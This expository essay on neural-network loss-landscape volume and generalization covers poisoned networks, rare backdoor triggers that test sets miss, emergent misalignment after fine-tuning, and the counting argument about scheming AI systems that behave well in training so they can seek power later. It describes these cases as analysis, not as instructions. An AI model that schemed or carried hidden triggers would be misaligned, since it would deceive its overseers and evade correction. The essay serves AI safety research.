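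Large overestimates, by contrast, are extremely unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the estimate has at most a $10^{-100}$ chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of $10^{100}$, and even that factor is negligible when volumes vary by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat higher estimates as better ones when tuning their method.

Their main correction is to sample flat directions more often and divide by a factor that compensates for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they find the flat directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. If the region were an ellipsoid with known axes, one sample would give its exact volume.

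Scherlis and Belrose also require the network's output probabilities to stay close to those of the original network, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01 nats, rather than requiring a low loss. They weight the region by the distribution of the initial weights, so the result is the probability that a randomly initialized network would behave nearly the same way as the original.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate of this probability is one in $10^{360,000,000}$, or about 39 bits of information per weight. That is more than the 32 bits ordinarily used to store a number. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or training has moved many weights far into the tails of the initial distribution. The estimated volume shrank throughout training, as expected if the network was storing more and more information.

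They also compared ordinary and poisoned training of an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10. For much of the training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the conflicting goals slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps, its volume fell below the ordinary network's, around the time its losses on new images and on the poison set began to diverge strongly. The poisoned network also ended with the smaller volume when Scherlis and Belrose measured the volumes on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. Local volume can therefore reveal overfitting that training accuracy doesn't show, although Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

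### More data and smaller regions

A poisoned network has to fit more examples than an ordinary one, and this might shrink its region even if the extra labels were correct. Fan, Sandlund and Ko tested this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* by training networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data and comparing the networks' volumes using the loss on the smallest training set.

On MNIST, a fully connected network trained on 60 images reached a test accuracy of 67.5%, and the same architecture trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both networks fit the 60 images, but the more accurate one had the smaller volume. It was also sharper by most other measures of how far the weights could move before the loss reached the cutoff. The results for CIFAR10 were similar.

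This contradicts the idea that flatter solutions always generalize better but is consistent with the argument from rarity, because 60 examples are probably below the crossover. As the training set grew, the inaccurate solutions stopped fitting it. In the image tasks, the accurate solutions then had the largest regions of those Fan and colleagues compared.

On MNIST, the greatest distance the weights could move in any sampled direction shrank roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.18}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A thousandfold increase in data therefore reduced this distance by a factor of only about 3.6. In a network with about 235,000 weights, that reduces the estimated volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude.

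Mislabelled examples shrank the regions more than the same number of correct ones did. On MNIST and CIFAR10, adding only about 3% wrong labels usually had a noticeable effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that most solutions in small regions generalize poorly and only a few generalize well, so an algorithm that looked only for sharp solutions would probably do badly.

With a fixed training set, solutions in regions of larger volume tended to be more accurate. Training with small batches instead of large ones led to larger regions and better test accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. Whether flatter solutions generalize better therefore depends on what made them flatter.

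The pattern was different for arithmetic modulo 97. A network learning this task can fit its training examples long before it answers new ones correctly, a delay called grokking. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the weights moved into a region of smaller volume.

For modular arithmetic and a spiral task, the solutions that training found sometimes had smaller volumes than solutions from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues reply that there may be so many of the smaller solutions that their total volume is greater. That is possible, but it means local volumes alone cannot refute the volume hypothesis, because any small region SGD finds might be one of many.

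### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the sharpness of a ReLU network can change while its predictions stay the same, as in the model $y = abx$. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged.

A two-layer network with one hidden ReLU unit, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 maps an input of 1 to an output of 6. Changing the weights to 0.2 and 30 leaves the output the same for every input. If the only training example is the input 1 with target 6, and the loss is half the squared error, the curvatures are as follows.

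| | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 0.2 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature along the incoming weight | 9 | 900 |
| Curvature along the outgoing weight | 4 | 0.04 |
| Sharpness | 13 | 900.04 |
| Each curvature times its squared weight | 36 | 36 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that every solution with some curvature has equivalent copies of arbitrarily high sharpness. A good solution can therefore have a copy that is sharper than any given bad solution. They also proved that the connected low-loss region around any solution has infinite volume, because it includes an endless series of rescaled copies of that solution.

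Restricting the region to straight lines from the solution does not fully solve the problem. Fan and colleagues calculated that this restricted volume stays the same under rescaling in a model with two weights. But in general, multiplying $n_1$ weights by $\alpha$ and dividing $n_2$ others by $\alpha$ multiplies the volume by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$. A network with 784 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs has 7,840 weights in its first layer and 100 in its second. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's therefore multiplies the volume by about $10^{2,330}$. Fan and colleagues scaled their random directions to the size of the weights to reduce such effects.

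The objection shows that sharpness and ordinary local volume are not properties of the function alone. It is a weaker argument against using them to predict where SGD goes, because SGD may never visit extreme rescaled copies. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, rescaled a trained network by a factor of 5.9 and continued training. Its sharpness jumped but soon fell again, and the network returned to nearly the same function.

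Zhang, Reid and colleagues also tested the probability that random initial weights produce a given function. Rescaling cannot change this quantity, because it already includes all of the function's rescaled copies. They used attack sets to produce solutions of varying quality. They identified each function by its labels on the training and test images and estimated its probability with Gaussian processes. The main experiments used 500 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR10, with two classes in each dataset.

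The logarithm of this probability correlated closely with test accuracy, while flatness correlated less closely. With Adam, and with a variant of SGD that explicitly searches for flat regions, the correlation between flatness and accuracy could disappear, although the networks were about as accurate as before. Flatness also kept increasing after the training error reached zero, even when the function no longer changed. These results favour total volume over local flatness as a predictor, but the estimates rely on an infinite-width approximation. Each estimate also covers a single labelling, so it does not give the total volume at a given test error.

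### Normalized measures and large-scale tests

Another reply to Dinh and colleagues is to adjust local measures for the size of the weights. In the example above, multiplying each curvature by its squared weight gives 36 for both networks. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) analyses such a measure under rescaling of whole layers and single units.

Adaptive sharpness applies the same idea to larger changes. It allows each weight to change in proportion to its size and takes the worst increase in the loss:

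$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho |w_i|} \; L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether sharpness predicts test error. It used the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if sharper networks always have higher test error and −1 if they always have lower test error. It also tested sharpness measures that adjust for the scale of the network's outputs.

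| Networks | Number | Relation between adaptive sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformers on ImageNet | 56 | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image and text model, further trained on ImageNet | 72 | Did not identify the best networks |
| BERT, a language model, further trained to compare sentences | 50 | Correlation of at most 0.04 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR10 | 200 | Correlations of 0.30 and −0.36 |
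| Vision Transformers on CIFAR10 | 200 | No strong positive relation, and −0.68 in one version |

The CIFAR10 results are the most relevant to interpolating solutions, because those networks had a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones tended to have a higher test error, but the relation disappeared when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks trained with different augmentation. Adaptive sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate. Ordinary sharpness does too, because large steps rule out sharp solutions, but a higher learning rate does not always improve accuracy.

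A diagonal linear network, with coefficients $\beta_i = u_i v_i$, suggests why no single measure of sharpness works everywhere. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have sums of 3 and 4 but largest values of 3 and 1. The sparse solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the dense one is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which measure is the better guide depends on whether the correct rule uses few inputs or many.

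Some researchers measure the sharpness of individual layers or combine sharpness with other quantities. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) found that the sharpness of individual layers was more informative than overall sharpness when blending the weights of CLIP models. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives error bounds that combine sharpness with the norm of the weights. Simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone.

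*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure based on the entropy of the Hessian and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses a geometry that does not depend on how the weights are parameterized, although the practical estimate is not exactly invariant. Its measure tracked generalization on MNIST and CIFAR10 better than ordinary sharpness did. But adaptive sharpness also looked promising on small datasets before Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it more widely, so success on MNIST and CIFAR10 is weak evidence that a measure will work elsewhere.

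### From local volume to SGD's choice

Divide the bad solutions into separate regions, and let $v_j$ be the volume of region $j$ under the distribution of the initial weights. If $d_j$ is SGD's average density in that region relative to the initial distribution, the probability of ending on a bad solution is

$$p = \sum_j v_j\, d_j$$

An estimate of local volume gives a value for only one $v_j$, and that value is usually too low. It gives no information about $d_j$ or the number of other regions. Measuring more poisoned networks can only raise the lower bound on the total bad volume, but the first premise of the argument from rarity requires an upper bound.

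Local volume is more useful for comparing two particular solutions. A volume ratio of $10^{10,000}$ may well explain why ordinary training never produces a given poisoned network. Whether SGD avoids bad solutions in general depends on the volumes summed over all solutions.

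## Solutions that pass the test set and fail elsewhere

In the argument from rarity, a solution counts as bad only if it makes too many mistakes on the distribution the training data came from. A network can have almost no true error and still behave badly on inputs that this distribution rarely or never produces, and more training data does not make such networks rarer.

### What more data cannot remove

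The survival factor $(1-E)^n$ depends on a network only through its true error $E$. Take two groups of weight settings, A and B, with the same true error and with volumes $V_A$ and $V_B$ before training. After $n$ examples, the ratio of the mean volumes that still fit the data is

$$\frac{V_A\,(1-E)^n}{V_B\,(1-E)^n} = \frac{V_A}{V_B}$$

A billion training examples do not change the odds of A relative to B, even if the networks in A behave well on unfamiliar inputs and those in B do not.

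Nearly the same is true of a rare flaw. Suppose A always answers correctly and B gives the same answers except on a trigger, where it is wrong. The table shows how likely B is to remain after a million training examples, and how many examples would give a 50% chance of removing it.

| Frequency of the trigger | Chance that B survives a million examples | Examples for an even chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
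| One in a thousand | $3 \times 10^{-435}$ | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.37 | 693,000 |
| One in a billion | 0.999 | 693 million |
| Never in the training distribution | 1 | No number is enough |

A test set has the same weakness because it comes from the same distribution. With 10,000 examples, it has a 99.999% chance of missing the one-in-a-billion trigger. But a service that answers a billion requests a day would receive the trigger about once a day, and anyone who knew it could use it at will.

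B can still have a much smaller volume than A, because its weights have to encode the trigger and the wrong answer as well as everything that A does. If this fixes 100 more two-valued weights, B has about $10^{-30}$ of A's volume, and random sampling would almost never find it. The preference for simple functions provides this protection only when the flaw makes the function more complicated.

### When the wrong rule is the simpler one

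Sometimes the flawed rule is simpler than the intended one. A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives an example from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the network learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. Both rules earn the same score on those levels, so the difference shows up only when the coin is placed elsewhere.

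Putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training episodes fixed the problem. The survival factor suggests why. If going right fails in all of those episodes, that rule has a true error of 2%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 episodes without an error is about two in a billion. The engineers could bring the failure into the training distribution because they knew which two rules to tell apart.

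Many changes of distribution are less harmful. According to Belrose and Pope, work by Miller and colleagues shows that training performance predicts test performance well even on test sets that look fairly different. One person who replied to their essay objected that the main plot in that work compares ordinary test accuracy with accuracy on the shifted set, and that training accuracy might be a weaker predictor. The objection matters for interpolating solutions because they all have the same training accuracy. Shifted test sets of ordinary examples also provide little evidence about rare triggers.

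### Narrow and broad solutions in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a small, specialized dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. A narrow solution that gives bad advice only about money would fit a dataset of risky financial advice, but training regularly produces a broad solution, which also fits the data but gives harmful answers on many subjects.

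Soligo and colleagues had already found the broad solution easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower one by changing the learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it repeatedly. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also produced a model that behaved better on other subjects.

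The largest such advantage was 17 points on a 100-point scale with 24 test questions, but only about 4 points with 200 or more, so most of the apparent advantage was probably noise. In general, the runs that fitted the financial advice more closely behaved worse elsewhere.

All the runs started from the same model, so the experiment shows where SGD goes from that start, but not that broad solutions fill more of the volume. The training loss also stayed above zero, so these solutions are only roughly comparable to interpolating ones. Some of the damage may come from further training erasing part of a model's earlier safety training, rather than from generalization. When Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

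The broad solution tends to give more harmful answers to questions that are closer to the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 questions that users had put to chatbots and measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each input. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. The correlation for single questions is probably weaker, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result.

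They also rewrote datasets without changing their content, for example by turning medical questions into programming tasks and programming tasks into requests for advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to response length. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an effect of differences in length. With the lengths equalized, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

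Different datasets can also lead to different broad solutions. Earlier work had found that the direction associated with misalignment in a model's activations was nearly the same across datasets. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found similar directions after training on medical and on financial advice, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its behaviour worse.

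The choice among solutions that fit about equally well is therefore far from random, and the original model's activations partly predict it. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so the volume of each solution under random initial weights may have little influence on which one it finds.

### The counting argument for scheming

Some researchers worry that an AI system might behave well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a system a schemer. A schemer could score as well in training as an honest system, and if it did, no amount of training data of the same kind would remove it. Carlsmith assumes that the system plans in pursuit of goals, and asks which goals SGD would give it.

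1. To score well without scheming, a system needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one that training rewards.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well in training is a useful step towards all of them. It might want paperclips, staples or happiness.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the systems that score well.
4. Other things being equal, SGD should select a schemer.

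Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any of the systems counted. SGD might favour one class of systems as a whole, just as a person who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten times as many Chinese ones.

Carlsmith also imagines that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal. If every step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. As noted earlier, an enormous required bias can amount to little information. But a step can separate the two classes only if they differ in training loss or in how easily SGD reaches them. Carlsmith suggests one such difference, that scheming takes extra computation.

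Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument: many different goals lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks should overfit. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430,096,561}$ functions fit the training problems. Almost all of these functions fail on the other problems, yet the trained network generalized. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does not sample anything like uniformly from the functions that fit. They reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any of them.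 They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger answered that a sound argument should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Simple rules then get higher counts, because they leave more of the program or network free to vary. This kind of count correctly predicts generalization, so the failure of the overfitting argument does not refute it. Those on Belrose and Pope's side of the discussion question whether reasoning about idealized computers carries over to neural networks.

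The comparison with overfitting is also weak because more data removes overfitted networks but not a schemer that behaves well throughout the training distribution. Belrose and Pope write that SGD only has to produce systems that behave well in all the situations "they are likely to encounter". One of the replies points out that training covers only the situations in the training distribution.

### Whether scheming takes up more volume

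Once both sides count weight settings, they disagree about how much of a network each kind of system constrains. A reply to Belrose and Pope describes a hypothetical program with the line "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory. The program is short because it doesn't specify the goal, and almost any goal it picks up would lead a capable planner to scheme.

Suppose an honest goal fixes 50 bits of the weights, while a schemer's goal is free but its ability to scheme fixes $k$ bits that an honest system does not need. The ratio of schemers to honest systems is then

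$$2^{\,50-k}$$

With $k = 30$, schemers outnumber honest systems by about a million to one, and with $k = 70$ the ratio is reversed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The reply is that $k$ should be small, because a powerful system can already plan and deceive, even though deception takes more computation than honesty.

Belrose and Pope doubt that networks store a goal in a separate place, because this would mean keeping information that is useless for the current task, and networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This is their strongest argument, because researchers can measure the bias. But they have measured it in simple functions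 of images or bits, and its effect on the goals of a system that plans is unknown.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) objects to counting goals at all, because the result depends on how one describes them. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circle, 1/2 if its midpoint is a random point on a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the disc. One reader replied that a network's weights provide a definite space, and that friendly systems would be a vanishingly small part of it. The author answered with an analogy from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

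For a network trained from scratch, the distribution of the initial weights determines which measure to use. It doesn't determine how much volume each class has or how SGD chooses between the classes, so defenders of the volume argument can rely on its choice of measure, but critics can still dispute its other premises.

| Premise | Side it helps |
|---|---|
| Volume counts weight settings, not functions or goals | Belrose and Pope against the strict argument, though its defenders can restate it over weights |
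| Bad solutions become rarer with more data | Belrose and Pope on overfitting, neither side on schemers that behave well in training |
| Simple functions have more volume | Carlsmith's side if scheming is the simpler solution, Belrose and Pope's if it is not |
| SGD has no exponentially strong preference for bad solutions | The side whose systems have more volume |

The last premise is reassuring about overfitting but could be alarming here. If schemers filled nearly all the volume of high-scoring solutions, SGD would usually produce one unless it were strongly biased towards honest systems.

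Neither side has measured the share of schemers. Scherlis and Belrose's local volume estimates could not measure it without major changes. Each estimate covers only one region and can count a schemer and an honest system as the same network if they behave the same on the chosen inputs.
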